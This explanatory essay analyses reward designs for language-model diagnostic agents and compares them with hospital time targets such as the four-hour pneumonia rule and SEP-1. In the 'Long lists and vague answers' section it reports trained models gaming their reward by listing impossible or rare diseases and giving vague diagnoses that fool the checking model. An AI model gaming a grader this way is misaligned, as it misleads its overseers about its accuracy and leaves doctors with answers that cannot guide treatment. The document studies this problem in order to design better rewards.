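ACTMED, the system in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, does not use this kind of training, so nobody has to collect thousands of scored cases first. A language model generates plausible results for each available test, and the system picks the test whose expected reduction in uncertainty, minus its cost, is largest. A doctor can look at the calculation before agreeing to a test.

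The rule works well when the goal is only to name the disease, but for choosing a treatment it has the same weakness as Murphy and Saenz's credit for certainty. The ultrasound scan lowers uncertainty by an average of 0.08 for the woman with a 5% chance of pneumonia and 0.36 for a patient with a 60% chance. If the scan's cost is equivalent to a 0.2 drop in uncertainty, the rule selects a scan for the patient at 60%, who should get antibiotics whatever the result, but not for the woman, whose treatment depends on it. Changing the weight on cost can't fix this, because any penalty low enough for the woman to be scanned also leads to a scan for the other patient.

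### Comparing each test with the alternatives

To give credit to individual tests as well as to the final diagnosis, *CDPR* tries out alternatives. At a point where the model's choice is uncertain, the program takes up to four likely next steps, continues the case several times from each, and scores every continuation:

value = 1 if the diagnosis is correct − 0.05 × number of tests − 0.02 × total cost − 0.10 × number of unavailable tests requested

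The credit for the step the model took is that step's average value minus the average across all the options. Suppose the model can order a scan or diagnose immediately, and three out of four continuations end correctly with the scan, compared with two out of four without it. Ignoring monetary cost, the scan is worth 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 and the immediate diagnosis is worth 0.50. The average is 0.60, so the scan gets a credit of 0.10 and the immediate diagnosis gets −0.10. Training adds half of this credit to the ordinary point for a correct diagnosis.

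To save computing time, the program usually skips points where the model nearly always makes the same choice, meaning that at least seven of eight sampled next steps are identical. The penalty may therefore never apply to a blood count that the model orders first for almost every patient, even though routine tests are a likely source of waste.

The training still worked. On 750 hospital cases, removing parts of the reward had these effects:

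| Version | Correct | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 53.1% | 2.10 | $36.65 |
| Correct diagnosis only | 47.3% | 2.55 | $52.30 |
| No penalty for the number of tests | 51.9% | 4.10 | $78.40 |
| No penalty for cost | 52.1% | 2.20 | $79.20 |
| No penalty for unavailable tests | 50.6% | 4.85 | $62.50 |

Without the cost penalty, the model ordered about as many tests as before but chose more expensive ones, and it ordered nearly twice as many when the penalty on the number of tests was removed instead. A designer who wants to limit both spending and needle sticks may therefore need both penalties. The versions with one penalty removed differed too little in accuracy to rank them.

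The weight on cost is hard to judge because *CDPR* doesn't give the unit of cost. If the unit is dollars, $50 of tests would cancel out the reward for a correct diagnosis. In the example above, a price of $10 would remove the scan's advantage.

Its comparison with a larger diagnostic model, DiagAgent-14B, also depends on what a diagnosis is worth. On cases from a private hospital, DiagAgent got 34.2% right at $263 per case, and the model trained with *CDPR* got 30.1% right at $17. The paper presents this as a good trade, since accuracy falls by about four points while the cost falls to about one-sixteenth. But each extra correct diagnosis from DiagAgent costs only about $5,900. At $100,000 per QALY, that is worth paying if a correct diagnosis gains the patient more than about three weeks of full health.

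### Rewarding agreement with past doctors

*CDPR* penalizes requests for unavailable tests, which it describes as infeasible. In practice, a test is unavailable when it isn't in the patient's record, usually because nobody ordered it. The penalty is twice the fixed penalty for an ordinary test. The policy is therefore penalized for requesting a useful test that the original doctors overlooked, and it learns to keep to the tests they usually ordered.

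The simplest reward of this kind measures overlap by dividing the number of tests on both the model's list and the doctors' list by the number on either. *MedAction* gives two reasons against using it. First, a published case can include redundant tests, or tests that doctors ordered to guide treatment after they knew the diagnosis, and it can lack tests that would have been just as reasonable. Second, existing models with higher overlap do not always diagnose more accurately. On a set of 300 rare-disease cases, a larger version of the MedGemma model agreed with the recorded tests slightly better than GPT-5.4 did, but it diagnosed 63% of patients correctly, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4.

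*MedAction* therefore gives credit only for tests that don't lead the model away from the truth. After each result, a program measures how far the model's leading diagnosis is from the correct one on a map of related diseases. The test keeps its credit if that distance stays the same or shrinks. The full reward is

1 if the diagnosis is correct + test credit, up to 0.4 − 0.02 × repetition + 0.1 × correct format

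where

test credit = recorded tests that the model ordered and that kept their credit / all tests that are in the record or that the model ordered

The repetition penalty became necessary because the model sometimes ordered the same test again under another name.

With this reward, a 27-billion-parameter model reached 77% accuracy on one benchmark and 73% on the rare-disease cases, up from 46% and 45% before any training. Part of that gain came from earlier training on worked examples, so a comparison with the overlap reward shows the new reward's effect more clearly. The share of tests followed by a move away from the correct diagnosis was 4.6% under the new reward, compared with 15.2% under the overlap reward.

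The tests ordered in the past still limit what the model can earn. Suppose the record lists ten tests and the model has ordered three of them, all with credit, for a test credit of 3/10 = 0.30. If it orders a sensible test that isn't in the record, the credit falls to 3/11 = 0.27. If it orders a fourth recorded test instead, the credit rises to 0.40, even when the model already had the right diagnosis and the result changes nothing. The cap limits this effect because the source cases average about five recorded tests, so two good ones are usually enough to reach 0.4.

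The reward has no price term, so an MRI and a urine test earn the same credit. Training on good examples may reduce redundant testing even without a price term. An earlier *MedAction* model was trained only on filtered examples, with no reward, and a doctor who didn't know which model was which judged 18% of its tests redundant, compared with 49% for the model it started from.

### Long lists and vague answers

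The correct diagnosis can also be a target for reward hacking. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model on pathology cases, in which doctors examine tissue and order further tests on it. The model first lists possible diseases and requests tests, then gives a final answer after seeing the results. Its reward is

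points for the diagnosis + 0.1 if the requested tests can separate the listed diseases − 0.3 if the program detects hacking

An answer in the wrong format gets only a penalty. If the correct disease is in place i on a list of n diseases, the points for the diagnosis are

e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

For the first list, τ is 0.8, so the correct disease on a list of three earns 0.73 points if ranked first, 0.21 if second and 0.06 if third. After the test results arrive, τ rises to 1.5, which favours shorter lists.

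Hua and colleagues found that models raised this reward in two ways. They added rare diseases to the list for every patient, including some impossible for a patient of that sex. They also gave descriptions so broad that the checking model matched them to many diseases. A doctor couldn't use either kind of answer to choose a treatment.

This formula gives very few points for a rare disease at the end of a list, about 0.02 if it is correct and fourth of four. But the training method compares several answers to the same case and rescales the differences between their scores. If all the other answers missed the disease, even 0.02 points may count as a clear success, which could explain why the habit spread.

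The checking model flags a diagnosis as impossible if it conflicts with the case or with basic medical facts. It flags a diagnosis as too vague if it also matches most of the diseases that the original doctors considered and rejected. Either fault brings the 0.3-point penalty and removes the points for the diagnosis.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model included the correct disease on its first list in 64.8% of cases and got the final diagnosis right in 38.2%. An untrained model more than four times its size scored 49.3% and 31.4%. Replacing the ranked points with a single point for any list that contained the correct disease lowered the final accuracy to 31.4% and lengthened the average list from 7.4 diseases to 9.6. The main comparisons don't include a version without the hacking penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty helped.

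Hua and colleagues evaluated the model with three checking models that had not scored its answers during training, and a human expert also graded 50 cases. Using separate checkers matters because a model can learn to exploit one checker's mistakes. *CDPR* used GPT-5.4 to judge diagnoses in both training and testing, so the kinds of answers it wrongly accepted in training would also raise the final score.

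This reward also has no penalty for tests, and the 0.1-point bonus is the same whether the model requests two tests or twenty. That is less worrying in pathology than elsewhere, because many of the tests are extra stains on tissue the patient has already given. The same reward would need a test penalty if it were used in an emergency department.

### What a price in dollars leaves out

An abdominal CT scan costs $800 in Ma and colleagues' price table. In a sample case from *CDPR*, a CT of the abdomen and pelvis costs $29.73, less than the price of three lactate tests. If the cost weight in *CDPR* applies to plain dollars, an agent that orders the scan at the lower price loses about 0.64 points, including the fixed penalty. To be worth ordering, the scan then has to raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by about 64 percentage points. At $800, the agent would lose 16 points, and the scan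 could never be worth ordering. A designer therefore can't assume that a weight chosen for one price list will work with another, even when both are in US dollars.

Nori and colleagues defend money as a useful stand-in for the other burdens of testing, since expensive tests are often also invasive or slow. That is true of many biopsies, but an MRI costs far more than a mammogram, and only the mammogram exposes the patient to radiation. *CDPR* prices a urine culture at $8.50 and a lactate test at $11.57, but the culture, the cheaper test, takes a day or more, which is too long for a patient with sepsis to wait.

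None of the training rewards described here has a delay penalty. Ma and colleagues list the time, radiation and invasiveness of several tests, including 20 minutes and 8 millisieverts for the abdominal CT, but leave these figures out of the reward. They suggest a hospital could combine them into a single penalty or set limits on them. Nori and colleagues say a practical system would have to consider discomfort, waiting times, risk to the patient and whether a test is available nearby.

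### Benchmarks without healthy patients

Journals publish cases because they are unusual. Nori and colleagues point out that none of their 304 patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives and don't know whether the gains would carry over to everyday medicine. The rare-disease cases in *MedAction* also include no healthy patients or harmless complaints.

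A system that always prescribed antibiotics would get a perfect score without ordering any scans on a benchmark that contained only patients with pneumonia. In a general practice, most of the people it treated would not have pneumonia, but the benchmark score would not reflect this.

Over-testing can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose one in 100 patients at a clinic has a disease as hard to diagnose as those in the Microsoft benchmark, and the budgeted version of MAI-DxO spends its usual $2,396 on each of the 100. The total is about $240,000, or $300,000 per correct diagnosis of such a disease, not counting harm from false alarms. A good system might spend much less on the other 99, perhaps by asking a few questions and sending them home. To find out whether MAI-DxO does this, researchers would have to add patients with colds, strained muscles or nothing wrong to the benchmark and score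 how it handles them.

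## Evidence from hospitals: time targets and prospective trials

Like a benchmark without healthy patients, a hospital's public scores can leave out people treated for a disease they don't have. In 2004, American hospitals began to publish the share of their pneumonia patients who got antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The score did not count patients who got antibiotics and turned out not to have pneumonia.

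A time target for treatment is a delay penalty applied to people. The hospital loses reputation or money when treatment comes late, and its doctors decide how to respond. Researchers can then check what happened to real patients' diagnoses, which a simulator can't show.

### The case for four hours

The target grew out of two studies of past patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) examined 13,771 people with pneumonia who had taken no antibiotics before reaching hospital. Of those treated within four hours, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of the others. If speed caused the whole difference, treating 91 more patients within four hours would prevent one death.

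Doctors recognise a typical case of pneumonia quickly, but a frail patient who arrives confused and without a fever may wait longer for a diagnosis and also be more likely to die, regardless of when antibiotics start. Pines (2009) raises this objection in *The Measurement of Time to Antibiotics for Admitted Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, a review for the American Academy of Emergency Medicine. He found eight studies of what happened when hospitals tried to speed up antibiotics or came under pressure to do so. None was a randomized trial, and Pines had written one of the eight.

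Two of the eight favoured the target. In a group of three hospitals, the share of patients treated within four hours rose from 42% to 87%, and deaths fell from 10.2% to 6.8%. But the hospitals had also made other changes, such as taking routine cultures. Deaths fell from 8.0% to 1.5% in low-risk patients and didn't fall in high-risk ones, which is not the pattern expected if faster treatment had saved lives. Hospitals that began to diagnose pneumonia in milder cases would see much the same pattern even if no patient's chance of survival had improved.

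The other favourable study covered 31 hospitals in Connecticut, where the death rate fell from 15.3% to 11.3%. But the share of patients in the highest risk group had nearly halved, and survival did not clearly improve after adjustment for risk. Hospital stays did get shorter, from seven days to five.

A British study is more informative because it had a comparison site. The share of patients who got a suitable antibiotic within four hours rose from 33% to 56% at the site where doctors tried to speed up treatment, and from 32% to 36% at the comparison site. Survival didn't change at either site.

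### What the deadline rewards

The American score counted only patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. A doctor who waited for an X-ray could miss the deadline for a patient who had pneumonia, but giving antibiotics to a patient who didn't have it didn't lower the hospital's score.

In the pneumonia example, suppose the scan result arrives after the deadline and the hospital loses the equivalent of 30 points for each pneumonia patient treated late. If p is the probability of pneumonia, scanning first now loses 2 + 39p points instead of 2 + 9p. The upper edge of the testing region drops from 42% to 16%, so a patient with a 30% probability of pneumonia gets antibiotics before the scan. The 30 points measure the hospital's loss from being late, which may bear little relation to the patient's loss.

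The four-hour deadline also doesn't match how infections get worse. It treats antibiotics given after 10 minutes and after 239 minutes as equally good, but a dose at 241 minutes as a failure.

Two surveys in Pines's review suggest that hospitals responded to the incentive. In 2006, 37% of the emergency departments that answered a survey of academic centres had policies of giving antibiotics before the X-ray result, and 41% moved patients with suspected pneumonia ahead of others. In North Carolina, 55% of 121 emergency doctors said that, to comply with the measure, they had prescribed antibiotics to patients they didn't believe had pneumonia.

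### Diagnoses before and after the target

Survey answers don't show how many patients were misdiagnosed. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first half of 2003, before a guideline recommended the four-hour limit, with those admitted in the first half of 2005. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

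| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia | 199 | 319 |
| Antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Nothing abnormal on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Final diagnosis of pneumonia | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Patients who had pneumonia | About 151 | About 188 |
| Patients who had something else | About 48 | About 131 |

Deaths didn't differ significantly between the two periods. The average number of antibiotics per patient rose from 1.39 to 1.66.

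Of the 120 extra admissions, about 83 were false alarms, but that alone doesn't show that the target did harm. In the pneumonia example, a missed case loses 100 points and an unneeded treatment loses 10. With those losses, the benefit of finding 37 more cases would outweigh the harm of 83 false alarms. It would not if each false alarm lost more than about 45 points, which is possible if a patient with heart failure spends two days being treated for the wrong disease. The study also doesn't show whether doctors would have missed those 37 patients without the target, or whether 2005 simply had a worse winter.

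Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients whom emergency doctors had diagnosed with pneumonia. The target for giving antibiotics was eight hours for the first group and four hours for the second. On admission, the odds that a patient met a fixed set of criteria for pneumonia were 39% lower in the second group. At discharge, 53.9% of the second group met the criteria, compared with 62.0% of the first, a difference just short of statistical significance.

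A news report by O'Reilly (2008) misstated the first result as doctors being 39% more likely to misdiagnose patients. The 39% is the increase in the odds, not the probability. At discharge, the share of patients who failed the criteria rose from 38.0% to 46.1%, an increase of about a fifth.

Patients received antibiotics only slightly faster under the shorter target, after an average of 158 minutes instead of 167. So this hospital seems to have lost accuracy for almost no gain in speed. The small gain also leaves some doubt about the cause, because if doctors weren't hurrying, something other than the target may have changed how they diagnosed pneumonia.

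### The national figures

Public reporting of antibiotic timing may not have led most hospitals to diagnose pneumonia or give antibiotics more often. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia*, a 2009 analysis of national survey data, covered 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these patients before public reporting began and in 11% afterwards. The share given antibiotics went from 34% to 35%. Neither change was statistically significant.

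Hospitals with high scores did differ from the rest in how long patients waited to see a doctor. Patients with respiratory symptoms waited an average of 38 minutes in the top fifth of hospitals and 66 minutes in the bottom fifth. Other patients also waited less in the top fifth. A hospital can therefore raise its score by running a faster department, which helps everybody and doesn't require guessing who has pneumonia.

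These figures make a large national rise in over-treatment unlikely, at least up to 2005. They don't rule out a loss of accuracy, since the survey didn't record whether the diagnoses were right. If false diagnoses and missed cases rose by the same number, the rate would stay the same. But it would be strange if a target that pushed doctors towards treating more people also made them miss more real cases.

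The two kinds of study also counted different patients. Kanwar and Welker started with patients diagnosed with pneumonia, while the national analysis started with everyone who had a respiratory complaint. The second group is better for finding over-treatment, but averaging across hospitals could hide a problem confined to some of them. Financial incentives may also matter. Pines describes a study of hospitals in a pay-for-performance scheme, where those with better antibiotic timing also gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and chronic lung disease. The national analysis couldn't identify which of its hospitals had money at stake.

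### From four hours to six, then to none

*Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008) criticizes the measure for pressing doctors to treat before they could be sure of the diagnosis. In April 2007 the National Quality Forum, which endorses such measures, had already replaced its four-hour version with a six-hour one. *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008) announced that Medicare would do the same from January 2009, and gave unintended consequences as one reason. The revised measure also excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain.

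In 2011, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also proposed dropping the six-hour measure because it could lead to inappropriate antibiotic use. Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History* lists the measure's removal in the rule for 2012. According to the earlier national analysis, its results didn't support relaxing the target. CMS acted on a plausible risk, although the evidence was mixed on how often the harm occurred.

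Medicare still pays hospitals partly according to how many of their pneumonia patients survive for 30 days. Survival is much closer to the true objective than the time of the first dose. Relabelling can still distort the measure, because a hospital that diagnoses pneumonia in healthier people will tend to have a better survival rate unless the risk adjustment accounts for the difference.

### The sepsis bundle

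The evidence for speed is stronger in sepsis. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients in New York State. Each extra hour before doctors completed a set of early steps was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. For a patient with a 25% risk of death, that raises the risk by about 0.7 percentage points an hour. The study was observational, so slow diagnosis of complicated patients could again explain part of the link.

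Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, began in 2015. It requires a lactate test, blood cultures and broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours, with further steps for the sickest patients. As Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) explains, a hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every required step. A forgotten repeat lactate test therefore counts as much as forgotten antibiotics. If a patient needs six steps and staff complete each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 74% of patients count as successes.

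As with pneumonia, the objection is that the time target pressures doctors to give powerful antibiotics and large amounts of fluid to people who may not have sepsis, and that the measure doesn't count the harm to them.

Supporters point to better survival among patients whose care met the standard. The nursing association NAHN DC cites a fall in mortality from 27% to 22%. But CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes research in which patients whose care did not meet the standard were older, had more illnesses and were harder to diagnose. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, meeting the standard was no longer associated with better survival.

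Comparing hospitals before and after the measure began is more useful. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle Performance Measure and Outcomes*, a study of 117,510 patients in 114 hospitals, did this over four years. Lactate testing rose at once, but the combined rate of death and discharge to a hospice didn't improve. Critics had feared that the measure would increase the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, but their use was already rising and the measure didn't change that trend.

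Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors, 5 of 12 studies linked compliance with SEP-1 to significantly lower mortality, and 1 of 5 studies of its introduction found a benefit. That study didn't account for the trend in deaths before SEP-1 began.

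Some specialists want Medicare to retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals by how many sepsis patients survive. Sepsis Alliance (2025), a patient group, wants both kinds of measure, because SEP-1 is the only national standard that checks whether patients get timely care. This is reasonable, since a hospital can learn from its survival rate that something is wrong without learning that antibiotics are arriving late.

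SEP-1 remains in force in 2026 and now affects how much Medicare pays hospitals. MHA's *Medicare Quality Programs Reference Guide* (2026), from an American hospital association, gives the standards for the fiscal year that began in October. Hospitals start to earn achievement points when they meet the measure for 61.8% of patients, which was the median in the comparison period. The top tenth of hospitals averaged 86.1%. Medicare withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their total scores. SEP-1 is one of six measures in a group worth a quarter of the total score, so for a hospital with $100 million in base payments, very roughly $83,000 depends on it. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) lists no change to SEP-1 but adds a measure of sepsis readmissions that will affect payments from fiscal year 2030.

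### England's four-hour target

From 2004, the government expected hospitals in England to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and it lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. A sprained ankle and a heart attack count equally toward the target, so it is a flat delay penalty up to the deadline.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, compared patients' actual waits with estimates of how long they would have waited without the four-hour target. The target shortened the waits of affected patients by 19 minutes, and their mortality fell by 14%. The evidence suggested that the shorter waits, rather than the extra hospital admissions that came with them, saved lives.

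The same data show that the four-hour target influenced doctors' decisions. An unusually large number of patients left the department just before four hours. Doctors also did more tests and admitted more patients, and admission ends the measured wait whether or not the patient needs a bed. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, hurrying no longer improves the hospital's score, so a hospital that cared only about the target would turn to someone who had waited three hours and fifty minutes.

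So a crude delay penalty did some good in England, even though it distorted decisions. Long waits there were common and harmful enough that almost any pressure to shorten them could help. In the American pneumonia studies, most patients were already getting antibiotics within four hours, so there was less to gain from treating them faster.

### From doctors to trained policies

A reward that penalizes late treatment but not needless treatment gives a trained policy the same incentive to prescribe before the scan that the four-hour rule gives doctors.

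The modest effects in hospitals are no reassurance about a policy trained on the same target. The national rate of antibiotic prescribing hardly moved when doctors faced the four-hour score, but they were also guided by their training, the patient in front of them and the fear of doing harm. A policy is trained only on its reward, so if that reward were the four-hour score, the highest-scoring policy would give antibiotics to everyone with a cough.

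Hospitals could also respond in ways that most trained policies can't. A manager can hire another nurse or rearrange the waiting room so that patients are treated faster without worse diagnoses. A policy that can only order tests and prescribe drugs has to skip tests to save time. But it can't relabel a patient to improve its score unless writing the diagnosis is one of its actions, as it is for many language-model agents.

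### Prospective trials of learned policies

A prospective trial applies a policy to new patients and records what happens to them, so researchers don't have to estimate from old records how well the policy would work. The two trials described here tested treatment policies, and neither assigned a penalty to diagnostic tests or delays.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Guangyu Wang, Xiaohong Liu and colleagues trained a policy to choose insulin doses for hospital patients, with a reward based on their blood sugar. In a trial of 16 patients, average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and nobody had severely low blood sugar. But there was no comparison group, and blood sugar often improves in hospital anyway as staff adjust treatment and control meals. The trial shows that doctors can use such a policy under supervision,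 but it provides little evidence about whether the policy chooses doses better than they do.

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette et al., 2022) reports a randomized trial with 278 people who had chronic back pain. Everyone got ten weeks of psychological treatment. In one group, a reinforcement learning program used patients' daily reports to choose a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call or a recorded message each week. The other group had a 45-minute call every week. After three months, patients in the program's group were doing no worse than the others. After six months, 37% of them could function meaningfully better, compared with 19% of the other group. The program used less than half as much therapist time.

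That is good evidence that a learned policy can save a scarce resource without harming patients. But rationing phone calls is much safer than rationing scans, because a therapist can make up for a short call the following week, while a patient whose pneumonia is missed may become seriously ill by then.

A trial of test or delay penalties would also need far more patients. Among people with a 5% chance of pneumonia, scanning everyone misses 5 cases per 1,000. If a policy with too high a test penalty missed 10 per 1,000, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would have to enrol everyone who comes in with a cough, including those who go home without a diagnosis, and follow them long enough to find the cases the policy missed.
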